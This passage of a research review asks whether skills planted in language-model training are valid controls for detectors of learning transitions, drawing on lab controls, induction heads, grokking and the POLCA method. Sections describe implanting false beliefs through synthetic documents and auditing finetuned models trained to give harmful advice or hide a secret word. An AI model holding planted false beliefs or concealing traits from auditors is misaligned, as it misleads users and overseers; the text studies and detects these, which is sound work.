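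The study has other limits. One person designed the artificial tasks, ran the large models and judged whether their results agreed. Because a run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000, Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different seeds. The transformers with Canon layers also encoded word positions differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The paper does not report the results of the runs that support one further prediction, about a component of the linear models that needs less compute.

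Even with more seeds, this would be indirect evidence about stage detectors, because the study compares architectures and does not time transitions. Allen-Zhu deliberately included enough examples of intermediate difficulty to make skills appear early and consistently on the artificial tasks, which removes much of the irregular timing a stage detector has to handle. Evidence on timing has to come from elsewhere, such as the stages Chan and colleagues saw in both planted and ordinary training.

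The artificial tasks also exaggerated differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu contrasts gaps such as 90 versus 5 per cent on these tasks with gaps of around 2 per cent in ordinary training. Exaggeration helps when comparing architectures, provided their order stays the same, but it helps less when testing whether a detector can find a weak signal. A closer parallel would be to rank several detectors on planted skills and check whether the order held on natural transitions, but that would require at least a few natural transitions with trustworthy dates.

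### Reading a failure on a harder test

Allen-Zhu also gave the large models an easy test and a harder test of retrieving a fact from the text in front of them. The easy test hides an artificial sentence about a "magic number" in unrelated text and then asks for the number. With about 500 tokens of text, all 24 configurations trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99.4 per cent. The harder test used five plain statements of people's birth years, spread through 500 tokens of Wikipedia. Transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, but some linear models with 1.3 billion parameters fell to about 72 per cent. At 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3 per cent. Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to the artificial sentence standing out from its surroundings, which gives a model a strong signal to keep it. The result supports, in another setting, the objection that planted skills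 are too easy to detect.

However, an even easier test made it possible to interpret the birth-year results. With no Wikipedia text between the statements, every configuration scored at least 99.1 per cent, so the models could handle the question, and their later errors came from the intervening text. Without that test, a low score might have meant only that the wording confused them.

A planted skill can do the same for a stage detector. If a detector reports nothing during an ordinary run, the team cannot tell whether the software is broken, the transitions were too faint to detect, or there were none. If it finds planted sums in the same run, the software is much less likely to be broken. For this purpose the sums *should* be conspicuous, because if the detector missed a faint control, the team could not tell whether the software was broken or the control was too faint.

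### Commutability

Medical laboratories have a standard, called commutability, for how closely a control must resemble the real thing. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response in a reference material as in a routine sample, across different measuring systems. They stress that a material can be commutable for one pair of measurement methods and not for another.

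*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* shows how a laboratory checks this. The researchers measured glucose in patients' samples with five portable instruments and a laboratory analyser. They plotted each instrument's readings against the analyser's, fitted a line and marked the band where 95 per cent of further patient samples should fall. A control that falls inside the band behaves like a patient's sample for that pair of methods. Commercial controls at three concentrations passed on three, two and four of the five instruments respectively. Whole blood that the researchers prepared themselves passed on all five at every concentration.

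This procedure could suit stage detectors because it compares methods with each other and doesn't need true values. A team could apply two detectors that assign a size to each change to natural transitions, then plot one set of sizes against the other. If the planted skill fell outside the band formed by the natural transitions, the team would know that it was unusual for that pair of detectors. This is more useful than a general verdict on whether planted skills are realistic. The team would still have to decide which natural events to include, and would miss any that neither detector could find.

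International standards require a check for commutability, but laboratories do not perform it routinely, according to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, which concerns a reference material for a common virus. Patients' samples are hard to obtain in sufficient quantity, so producers grow the virus in tissue culture. The resulting materials are commutable for some pairs of methods but not for others.

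### What RNA spike-ins show

The nearest laboratory counterpart to a planted skill is an RNA spike-in, which is artificial RNA added to a sample in a known amount. The best-known set, from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC), has 92 sequences. RNA sequencing estimates how active each gene is by counting its RNA copies, but it captures only some of them, and the proportion varies between samples. Researchers can use spike-ins to correct for this variation. If the spike-ins give twice as many counts in one sample as in another, researchers can halve all the counts in the first sample. This correction, called normalisation, works only if the artificial RNA responds to the procedure as natural RNA does.

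Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, found the ERCC spike-ins too unreliable for the standard forms of this correction. Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing*, found spike-ins reliable enough for single cells. They placed one mouse cell in each well of a plate and added two different sets of spike-ins, either separately or mixed beforehand. In the premixed wells, the ratio between the sets could vary only through noise or because the sets behaved differently. They calculated that these differences in behaviour would add an error of at most about 8 per cent to the corrections, which were themselves about 30 per cent or more. Lun and colleagues suggest that the two findings differ because it is harder to decide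 how much spike-in to add to a bulk sample, which contains many cells.

Their experiment compared artificial RNA with other artificial RNA, and Lun and colleagues acknowledge that natural RNA probably differs more. But they also explain why a control can behave differently from the real thing and still be useful. Suppose the procedure captures a share r_1 of natural RNA in one cell and r_2 in another, and captures artificial RNA a times as well in both. The ratio of the spike-in counts is then

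a r_1 / (a r_2) = r_1 / r_2,

so the factor a cancels. If a varies from cell to cell, it does not cancel, and the correction is wrong.

A planted skill can therefore give stage detectors a much stronger signal than a natural transition and still be used to rank them fairly, as long as the signal is stronger by the same factor for every detector. The previous section's figures suggest that this condition often won't hold, since the ratio of planted to natural signal was about fifteen times higher in squared loss changes than in overall training loss. Comparing two thresholds for the same detector is safer, because both use the same signal.

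The factor can also vary with the thing under study. In *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies*, much of the variation in ERCC counts followed the differences between the three people whose cells the researchers compared. A planted skill would have the same problem if its signal grew or shrank as ordinary training progressed. Planting similar skills at several onsets would help reveal this.

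Artificial controls can also be hard to detect. The ERCC spike-ins come in two mixtures, and *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* gives the ratios between them as 4:1, 1:2, 1:1.5 and 1:1, with 23 sequences at each. The 1:1 group serves as a negative control, and the other 69 sequences differ in concentration between the mixtures. In *Using Synthetic Mouse Spike-In Transcripts to Evaluate RNA-Seq Analysis Tools*, a standard analysis detected only 26 of those 69, and none below a certain concentration. Because the spike-ins covered a range of strengths, the researchers could estimate the weakest signal their method could find. A team could do the same by planting a skill at several doses, if the model learned it at each one.

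Harder controls also separate methods better in practice. *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study using the Quartet and MAQC reference materials* compared laboratories on two sets of biological samples. Scores on the Quartet set, in which gene activity differs only subtly, covered a wider range than scores on the MAQC set and better revealed differences between laboratories and analysis tools. Both sets were natural samples, so the advantage came from the size of the differences rather than from using real material instead of artificial material.

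## Do planted and natural abilities emerge in the same way?

The cleanest test would have one model learn an ability from ordinary text and another learn the same ability from planted examples, then compare how it developed in each. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from four studies. Two followed models through pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The other two taught invented facts to already trained models through finetuning, a short period of extra training on narrower material. None of the four was designed to check a stage detector.

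### Inserting artificial data before a natural transition

An attention head is a model component that, at each position in a text, takes a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. Suppose a story introduces a character called Ottoline Marsh and later mentions "Ottoline" again. At the second "Ottoline", a type of attention head called an induction head puts much of its weight on the word that followed the first one, which raises the probability of "Marsh". Because the head copies from earlier in the text, it also works for names that did not appear in the model's training data.

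In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan tracked the formation of induction heads using random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. A head's score is the average attention weight from positions in the copy to the tokens the head should be copying. The score is around 0.1 before induction heads form. In Pythia-14M, it rose to between 0.4 and 0.5, mostly between training steps 1,200 and 2,000. A head could attend to the right token without affecting the model's output, so they also switched the head off and measured how much less strongly the model favoured the correct answer. This effect grew over the same period.

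To find the training samples behind the rise, they used influence functions, which estimate how a measurement would change if one sample counted slightly more in training. Let f measure how strongly the head promotes the token to be copied. The influence of a sample z is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that sample, ∇f is the gradient of the measurement, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without H, this would be the same kind of dot product that measures whether practice on the planted sums helps with web text. The factor H⁻¹ reduces the effect of directions in which the loss curves steeply. Inverting H for a whole model is impractical, so Chen, Luo and Pan approximated it and kept only the parameters of the head itself. Their formula therefore leaves out samples that help the head indirectly, for example by improving an earlier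 component on which it relies.

They scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, then retrained the model to test the scores. Hiding the highest-scoring samples (at most a tenth of the total) made the heads emerge later, and duplicating them made the heads emerge earlier. Doing the same with random samples made little difference. Samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens also helped less than the top-ranked ones, so the ranking reflected something more specific than repetition. The heads eventually reached similar scores in every version.

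For the artificial samples, a large language model described the patterns in the 2,000 top-ranked texts and wrote programs to generate more texts with those patterns. The team then compared top-ranked natural samples, artificial samples and random ones, in quantities of 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000. It inserted each batch either all at once after step 900 or evenly between steps 900 and 1,400. Including a baseline, the team trained Pythia-14M 25 times. These quantities are large. When spread over 500 steps, the smallest makes up about 2 per cent of the training data in those steps and the largest between 16 and 20 per cent, depending on whether the insertions replaced ordinary samples or were added to them.

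The artificial samples stayed ahead up to 50,000 insertions. If Chen, Luo and Pan are right that these samples led because they were clean and lost the lead at 100,000 because they lacked variety, planted data does not automatically produce a sharper transition. The sharpness would depend on choices a team can change, such as the number of templates and the amount of added noise. However, the design allows only one run per condition, so some of these differences could be random variation between runs.

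The schedule also mattered. Natural samples always worked better when spread out, which Chen, Luo and Pan attribute to the disruption that a concentrated burst causes. Artificial samples also worked better this way at the smaller quantities but not at the largest, and the researchers do not explain the difference. A team that adds its planted data in a single block may therefore get a different transition from one that mixes the same data in gradually.

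Chen, Luo and Pan also looked at what makes the natural transition abrupt. The influential samples were evenly distributed through the training data, which is evidence against a sudden supply of useful text as the cause. High-scoring samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 were still effective when the team moved them to steps 1,400 to 1,500. The heads continued to develop even when the team hid a random 95 per cent of the samples during the window. They conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the number of training tokens passes a threshold.

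Taken literally, that explanation fits the last result badly, because removing 95 per cent of the tokens should have slowed the accumulation about twentyfold. Perhaps the remaining 50 or so samples per step still gave a noisy estimate of the same gradient, so the number of steps mattered more than the number of tokens. Under either explanation, a steady supply of examples led to an abrupt gain. Planted skills can also appear abruptly when their examples are supplied at a constant rate, so abruptness alone does not show that an ability was planted.

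Although induction heads are not a planted skill, the experiment shows that artificial text can strengthen the same kind of component as ordinary text does. The method also worked across model sizes, with samples based on Pythia-14M raising the scores of models with 14 to 160 million parameters by 10 to 16 per cent.

The natural transition had two further features that an isolated planted skill may lack. First, when Chen, Luo and Pan made the induction heads emerge earlier or later, the model's ability to use long contexts in Wikipedia text improved or worsened accordingly, although they concede that some other factor could have affected both. Second, in the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some induction heads while strengthening others. One head's score fell by 0.26, and a detector that followed only that head would have recorded a loss even though its function had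 probably moved to other heads.

### Comparing countries at two scales

Chan and colleagues' study of country comparisons comes closer to the ideal test because it found the same stages in the same order (familiarity, position, correct answer) in small models trained with planted sentences and in large models trained without them.

To identify the stages, Chan and colleagues presented every pair of countries in both orders at each checkpoint and fitted a formula to the model's choices, whether right or wrong:

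P(model chooses the first country) = σ(b + w_n log(n₁/n₂) + w_v log(v₁/v₂)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, n₁ and n₂ count how often the training text has mentioned each country so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the countries' areas. The constant b captures any preference for a position. The formula can separate strategies that lead to different choices. For example, the OLMo-2 training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but Brazil is much larger, so a model that goes by familiarity will disagree with one that knows the areas. Chan and colleagues removed each term in turn and recorded how many percentage points the formula's accuracy in predicting the model's choices fell. They defined the stage by the term whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

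The small models trained on about a billion tokens, which they saw twice in 7,560 steps. Chan and colleagues trained three seeds at each dose, so these results are less likely to be due to chance than those from the 25 runs on induction heads. The familiarity stage was almost identical at doses of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. It was strongest at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Chan and colleagues first evaluated the models at step 200, so the stage may have peaked earlier. The models skipped the position stage at the highest dose, but at the two lowest doses it lasted until the end of training.

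The surrounding text also affected how the skill first developed. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, Chan and colleagues evened out how often countries appeared, first in the planted sentences, then in the natural text, then in both. The familiarity stage remained strong whenever the natural text was uneven, whether or not the planted sentences were, and nearly vanished when both were even. For a similar task about people's birth years, the planted sentences mattered more, perhaps because people appear much less often in the natural text (at most 9,598 times, compared with 165,998 for the most common country). To even out the natural text, the researchers had to select different documents, which may have changed the training data in other ways.

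A planted skill can thus take on some of the history of the words it uses. The modular sums would have no such history.

A small model might pass this test by memorising the planted comparisons. To check for this, Chan and colleagues trained a model at the 1 per cent dose with a fifth of the 23,220 pairs left out. Late in training, area predicted the model's choices about as well on the left-out pairs as on the others, so the model had learned something that applied beyond the pairs it was trained on.

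What it learned is less clear. Every country still appeared in many planted comparisons, so a model that read that Brazil is larger than France and France is larger than Belgium could build a ranking without connecting it to anything the web text says about area. The formula would count this as the correct method. The planted sentences also used the exact wording of the test questions. The larger models, by contrast, had to get their knowledge from ordinary text.

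These were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each, using three wordings of the question. The two smaller models came to favour a position and never learned to compare areas. The correct method appeared after about a trillion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model and about 400 billion in the largest.

They then gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, such as the box-office takings of films, each in two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. Familiarity was the dominant strategy at the first checkpoint in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the familiar answer is usually wrong. The early preference for familiar items is therefore unlikely to have been partial knowledge of the answers.

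This is the best available evidence that a planted skill can predict the course of a natural one. But Chan and colleagues compared small models trained with planted data to large models trained without it, so the models differed in both size and data. They could not avoid this, because models with 163 million parameters did not learn the task from natural text alone. They also chose the three terms in their formula after trying a much longer list, and a different internal process could produce the same sequence of choices. They acknowledge having no causal evidence about the data at large scale.

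The planted ability emerged much earlier than the natural one. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the small models began using the correct method after about 2,500 steps, or 655 million tokens. The largest OLMo-2 model needed roughly 600 times as many tokens. Its accuracy rose from about 60 per cent at 202 billion tokens to 82 per cent at 697 billion, and then fluctuated between 79 and 87 per cent. The change was not especially abrupt in the small models either. At the same dose, the influence of area on their choices grew steadily after it first appeared, which is evidence against the assumption that planted skills always arrive in one jump.

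### Facts that stay separate

Natural abilities are useful partly because a model can combine them with other things it knows. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine invented facts in this way. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. One fact might name Russ's spouse, and another might give the city where that spouse was born. A model has to combine the two to answer where Russ's spouse was born.

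They made 693 such pairs of facts, each in many wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. All four models recalled the individual facts in these 243 pairs and did well on the combined questions if they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the team could measure, the loss on the correct answers was almost the same as on answers shuffled between questions.

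Balesni and colleagues looked for a mechanical cause of the failure. A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so the first fact must be available in an earlier layer than the second. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above, but the model still could not combine them. Storage order was unlikely to be the whole explanation, since facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. Extra training that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally did not help either.

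The outcome changed when one of the two facts was real. Using 17 small datasets, the team taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. The model knew more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without writing out any intermediate steps, it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly, which is clearly above chance but well below the 65 per cent it could be expected to reach at best.

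Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the spouse's name differently when it is the answer to one question and when it is the subject of another. During training on invented facts, the name appears in both roles, but retrieving it as an answer would then not help the model look up the next fact. A real programming language has appeared in both roles many times in ordinary text, which would fit the better result, but Balesni and colleagues did not test this and leave the difference unexplained. Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the question itself.

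For a stage detector, this means perfect scores on a planted skill do not show that the model has connected it to anything else. The modular sums resemble the case where both facts are invented, because the numbers, the operation and the notation are all new. A natural gain in arithmetic could also affect how the model reads recipes, dates and prices. A detector that relies on these wider changes might correctly react to the natural gain and find nothing in the planted one.

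### Telling implanted beliefs from genuine ones

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents an implanted fact the same way as one it learned naturally. They wrote documents as if a false claim were true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried implanting claims by stating them in the model's instructions or by editing its parameters directly.

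The claims ranged from plausible news about events after the model's training data ended to contradictions of basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Most of the finetuned beliefs affected the model's behaviour well beyond the claim itself. A model that had learned a false baking temperature used it when writing software for an oven, and usually maintained the claim when another model argued against it.

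This seems to conflict with the two-hop study's results on isolated facts, but the training material was very different. The documents placed each claim in a detailed story with background and consequences, and they were about things the model already knew, such as ovens. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' variety was an important reason beliefs spread to new situations.

They then compared internal activity using a probe trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. For all but the most blatant falsehoods, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But it did much the same when the claim appeared only in the model's instructions, and the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence that a belief resembles a natural one.

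In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to recognise falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all claims about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of the five about slightly earlier events. At least by this measure, plausible implanted facts were indistinguishable from genuine ones.

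The failures are easier to interpret than the successes, because a probe can separate two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to belief. The machine-written documents might use different words from ordinary text, or the model might retain some trace of when it learned each fact. The team included implanted true facts to control for this, since a probe that only recognised implanted material would classify them as false too and lose accuracy. When the team removed these true facts from the probe's training data, the probe became better at identifying false claims about the earlier events, which suggests that it had begun to use signs of implantation.

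Even the controlled probe relied on some such cues. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes and found that it used features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. Their machine-written documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this difference. With planted sums, a team could test whether a probe had detected the skill or only the notation by adding a second set of material that uses the same notation but contains nothing to learn, such as sums with random answers.

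### From finetuning to pretraining

The two finetuning studies are only indirect evidence about skills planted in pretraining. Both test what models know after training and don't track when the knowledge appeared. Finetuning also concentrates the planted documents at the end of training, when the model already has most of its knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. These conditions could make implanted knowledge more isolated than if the same documents had been scattered through pretraining. They could also make it less isolated, because a finished model has far more knowledge for a new fact to connect with than a model at step 10,000.

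Balesni and colleagues defend the comparison with an example. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A", and researchers have seen this after pretraining on natural text, pretraining on artificial text, and finetuning. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained from scratch on artificial facts for many passes, eventually learned to combine them, although the ability did not extend to unfamiliar cases. The finetuning results show that a model can recall planted knowledge perfectly and still be unable to combine it, but they do not show how often this would happen in pretraining.

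### What a planted skill reproduces

The best-supported similarity is that planted and natural abilities develop in the same order, provided that the planted task offers the same shortcuts as the natural one. In country comparisons, models first used an easy strategy based on familiarity, whether or not anyone had planted anything. Modular addition lacks that shortcut, so following it correctly doesn't show that a detector can follow a skill that starts with one.

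There is also some evidence for a shared mechanism. Artificial samples strengthened induction heads, and a probe trained to tell implanted facts from natural ones could not distinguish the most plausible implanted facts. In both cases the planted material built on something the model was already learning or knew. Nobody has shown a shared mechanism for a self-contained task in invented notation. Small and large models agreed in their answers on country comparisons, but this does not show that similar components produced those answers.

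Speed does not carry over from planted to natural abilities, because it depends on the dose and on the size of the model. Sharpness does not carry over either, and a difference in sharpness can matter more to a detector than it appears to. For example, suppose a planted and a natural ability each rise from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a detector uses the formula for the sharpest upward bend from the BERT study by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, with its window Δ set to 500 steps. The formula's largest value is about 0.83 if the planted ability takes 400 steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and about 0.03 if the natural ability takes 4,000 steps. A threshold of 0.5 would look cautious on the planted run but would miss the natural ability entirely, even though the two gains are equally large.

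When everything in the planted task is new, links to other knowledge are the property of natural abilities that the planted skill is least likely to share. Once its model has learned the sums, a team can check for these links by stating in a prompt that one of the invented symbols stands for the number of days in a week, then seeing whether the model can use that symbol in a sum. If it can't, a detector's success on the sums is weak evidence that it would detect natural abilities that draw on many others.

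## Does success on conspicuous signals carry over to subtle ones?

Even if planted and natural abilities emerged in exactly the same way, a detector could find one and miss the other simply because one signal was stronger. A near-perfect score on strong signals can also hide large differences between detectors. Suppose a detector takes a reading at each checkpoint, the readings vary randomly with standard deviation σ, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ above its usual level. If the noise follows a normal distribution and a transition raises the reading by s, the probability of an alarm is

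Φ(s/σ − 3),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Say a planted skill raises detector A's reading by 10σ and a natural transition raises it by 4σ. Detector A then finds practically every planted skill and 84 per cent of natural transitions. Detector B responds equally strongly but has twice the noise, so by its own σ the same two changes are worth 5σ and 2σ. It finds 98 per cent of planted skills but only 16 per cent of natural transitions. A team that tried both detectors on ten planted runs would probably see no difference between them.

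These numbers are illustrative. Empirical evidence on how well detectors work on weaker signals is scattered, and the most direct example comes from an entirely artificial task.

### An easy and a hard target in one task

Kangaslahti and colleagues used POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a three-step method, to separate carrying from the other skills in three-digit addition.

The first step is to choose directions in parameter space. A model with nine million parameters has nine million independent directions, most of which hardly affect the loss. At regular checkpoints, the researchers compute the direction in which the training loss curves most steeply, excluding the directions they already have. In the arithmetic test, they did this every 200 steps and got 50 directions. The model only swings back and forth along some steep directions, so they discard any direction along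 which the average loss rises over the run.

The second step is to split each token's loss change among these directions. Between checkpoints t and t + 1, the change in the loss on token x that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_(t+1) − θ_t)).

The slope of a token's loss along direction b, multiplied by how far the model moved along b, gives approximately how much that movement changed the loss. For example, if the slope is −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the model moves 0.1 along each, the loss changes by −0.2 and +0.1. The plain loss would show only the total, −0.1. A further term corrects for curvature, although Kangaslahti and colleagues found it made little difference. Adding up the changes from the start of training gives one curve per token for each direction.

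The third step is to group tokens whose curves have similar shapes. The researchers do this separately for each direction, after removing the tokens whose loss rises along it (about 47 per cent on average in the arithmetic test). The clustering algorithm also leaves out curves that fit no group. Because each direction has its own groups, one token can belong to several, such as a group of hundreds digits and a group of carries.

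Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small transformer on sums of two three-digit numbers and followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. Whether each digit needs a carry can be worked out from the sum. In 347 + 285, for example, the tens digit of the answer needs a carry because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and so does the hundreds digit. They measured each group's purity, the share of its digits that need a carry, and reported the purest group each method produced. They left out groups made up mostly of thousands digits, where a carry only means that the answer begins with 1 instead of 0.

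| What the researchers clustered | Highest carry purity | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss changes split by individual parameter | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

The second row is an earlier method called loss change allocation. Clustering on plain loss is close to useless for detecting carrying, because a group formed without regard to carrying would have a purity of about 0.47. This is because 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits need a carry if the digits are random. Yet the same clustering recovered digit positions fairly well, because the model learned them at clearly different times.

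A team that checked the plain-loss method only against digit positions would have concluded that it worked. Digit positions and carrying came from the same model, data and symbols, so none of these can explain why the method found the first and missed the second. The result also shows that a hard target need not come from natural text. A team could replace the modular sums with three-digit addition in invented digits and score a detector separately on digit positions and carrying. The invented digits would still be conspicuous when they first appeared, but a detector that reacted only to them could not distinguish carries from other digits.

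POLCA's score of 0.973 might be lower on a new task, because Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the method on the same arithmetic task they scored it on. They used the clustering settings that worked best there, and they tried several ways of choosing directions and kept the best one. POLCA also had more chances than plain loss to score well, since it produced groups for many directions and only the purest counted. However, its second and third purest groups still reached 0.946 and 0.903, so the result does not depend on one lucky group. Finding the purest group required the answer key, which nobody would have for an unknown natural skill.

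For a stage detector, the larger limitation is that purity doesn't measure timing. The answer key shows which digits need a carry but not when the model learned to carry. The table's last column does concern timing, since it counts groups whose sharpest bend falls, on average, after step 1,000, where the overall loss flattens out. But this count isn't a hit rate, because nobody knows how many late breakthroughs there were.

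In the row for random directions, POLCA sorted carries almost as well as before but produced hardly any late breakthroughs. Both versions would have scored well on a planted skill that had labels for its examples but no measured acquisition time. To score the timing, a team would need a separate measurement, such as repeating Naidu and colleagues' erasure of the carry at successive checkpoints.

### The same method on English

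Kangaslahti and colleagues also ran POLCA on a 40-million-parameter model they trained on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one group of tokens with a simple label. Software produced the labels by tagging each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A label counted as simple if one or two tags at a given position covered at least 70 per cent of the group, as in "a token after punctuation". The researchers refined the labels by hand after looking at typical examples.

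Some groups are quite specific. One contains "to" and "from" when they come after the first clause of a sentence. Another contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and its curve mirrors that of a group of phrases that look similar but don't rename a noun, such as items in a list. Clustering the plain loss found only a simpler skill, continuing a noun that the tokenizer had split into several pieces.

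The 22 out of 26 is not a success rate comparable to the 0.973, because no list exists of the skills the model learned from Wikipedia, so the test could not reveal a missed skill or a false one. A simple label shows that a group is easy to describe, not that the model learned its members together. Some parts of speech are so common that random groups might also get simple labels, so it would be useful to count how many random groups of the same size do. Conversely, directions without a simple label may well contain skills that parts of speech cannot describe, as Kangaslahti and colleagues point out.

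The arithmetic result makes the English result more believable because it shows that POLCA can separate skills that overlap in the plain loss. How much more depends on whether English skills resemble carrying in arithmetic in the ways that affect POLCA's results, which neither test measures.

### A detector for grokking

Grokking, the late jump from memorising examples to handling new ones, is one of the most conspicuous transitions in training. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built a detector for it and reported both its successes and its false alarms. They trained small transformers only on modular addition and defined the onset of grokking as the first step at which accuracy on unseen sums passes 99 per cent.

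Their detector follows 100 training sums. At each step it records the log-probability that the model gives to each correct answer, then summarises the 100 values by 19 quantiles (the value that 5 per cent of them fall below, the value that 10 per cent fall below, and so on). Within each window of training steps, it fits a linear rule for how the quantiles change from one step to the next. If ξ_t stands for the quantiles over a few consecutive steps and ξ̂_t for the rule's reconstruction of them, the residual is

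√(Σ‖ξ_t − ξ̂_t‖²) / √(Σ‖ξ_t‖²).

A low residual means the answers were changing in a regular way. The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

Wang and colleagues tested this detection rule on 17 runs with new random seeds, of which five grokked and 12 did not. They left out runs in which the model learned the general rule early. The detector caught four of the five grokking runs but also raised alarms in six of the other 12, so six of its ten alarms were false. The median warning came 1,068 steps before onset, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching four of five runs is compatible with a true rate of 28 to 99 per cent.

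A lower threshold detected all five grokking runs but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12 others. A higher one cut the false alarms to three but detected only two of the five grokking runs. On another set of runs, which reused earlier seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the results depend on the seeds, and they do not claim to have calibrated the threshold.

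A conspicuous transition is therefore not necessarily easy to detect without false alarms. The non-grokking runs were valuable negative controls because testing on grokking runs alone would not have revealed the problem. Some of those alarms may have followed real changes of another kind, since a model that never learns the general rule can still memorise its training data. They still count as false alarms because the detector is meant to detect grokking.

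How well timed the alarms were depends on the date used for scoring. They came well before the jump in accuracy, but they may have been on time for useful features that formed earlier. Checking this would require measuring those features in the same runs.

The scoring method also changes which detector looks better. Wang and colleagues compared the residual with the total size of the model's parameters on 22 runs. Peak parameter size correctly ranked a random pair of one grokking and one non-grokking run 98 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the peak residual. But when they set each signal's alarm threshold for a 50 per cent false-alarm rate on one set of runs and applied it to another, the residual caught 75 per cent of grokking runs and parameter size caught none. They caution that neither comparison settles which signal is better. A team ranking detectors on planted skills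 could get either order, depending on whether it asked which runs contained a transition or when the transition happened.

All these detection results concern modular arithmetic. The detector also worked on some runs of modular multiplication, though it gave less advance warning. It failed on some variants of the addition task, including one in which the model trained on half of all the sums. Wang and colleagues make no claim about other settings.

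The detector is also hard to use on ordinary training because it tracks the answers to 100 examples of a task that someone must choose in advance. In a web-text run with planted sums, the team could easily supply 100 sums. To find a natural transition the same way, the team would need examples of an ability it had not yet identified. The planted skill would therefore be an easier test even if its signal were no stronger, because the team would already know which task to track.

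### Readable traces of narrow finetuning

The clearest case of artificial signals making a method look good comes from tools that compare a model before and after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models that researchers had finetuned to have a known peculiarity, starting from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to treat false facts as true, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

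The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the peculiarity. They recorded both models' internal activity on the first five tokens and averaged the difference. They then found the tokens this average most resembled, which included "Culinary" after finetuning on cake baking. They also added the average to the model's internal activity as it wrote, which pushed the text towards the subject of the finetuning.

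To measure how informative these clues were, the researchers gave them to a language model and asked it to work out what the finetuning had been about. With the clues and five questions to put to the finetuned models, it identified at least the general subject for 91 per cent of the 33 models. With 50 questions but no clues, it did so for 39 per cent. It gave a more detailed description, including specifics such as the false baking temperature, for 30 per cent when it had the clues and 1 per cent when it did not.

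The comparison tool revealed less about ordinary finetuning than these results would suggest. When the researchers applied it to models trained broadly as chat assistants, they found few or no readable traces. Finetuning for a particular field, which is narrower, left weaker traces that the tool could partly read. Critics of planted skills predict this pattern, but the comparison is not quite even. Chat training covers so many subjects that it may have no single theme to find, in which case finding little or nothing would be partly correct.

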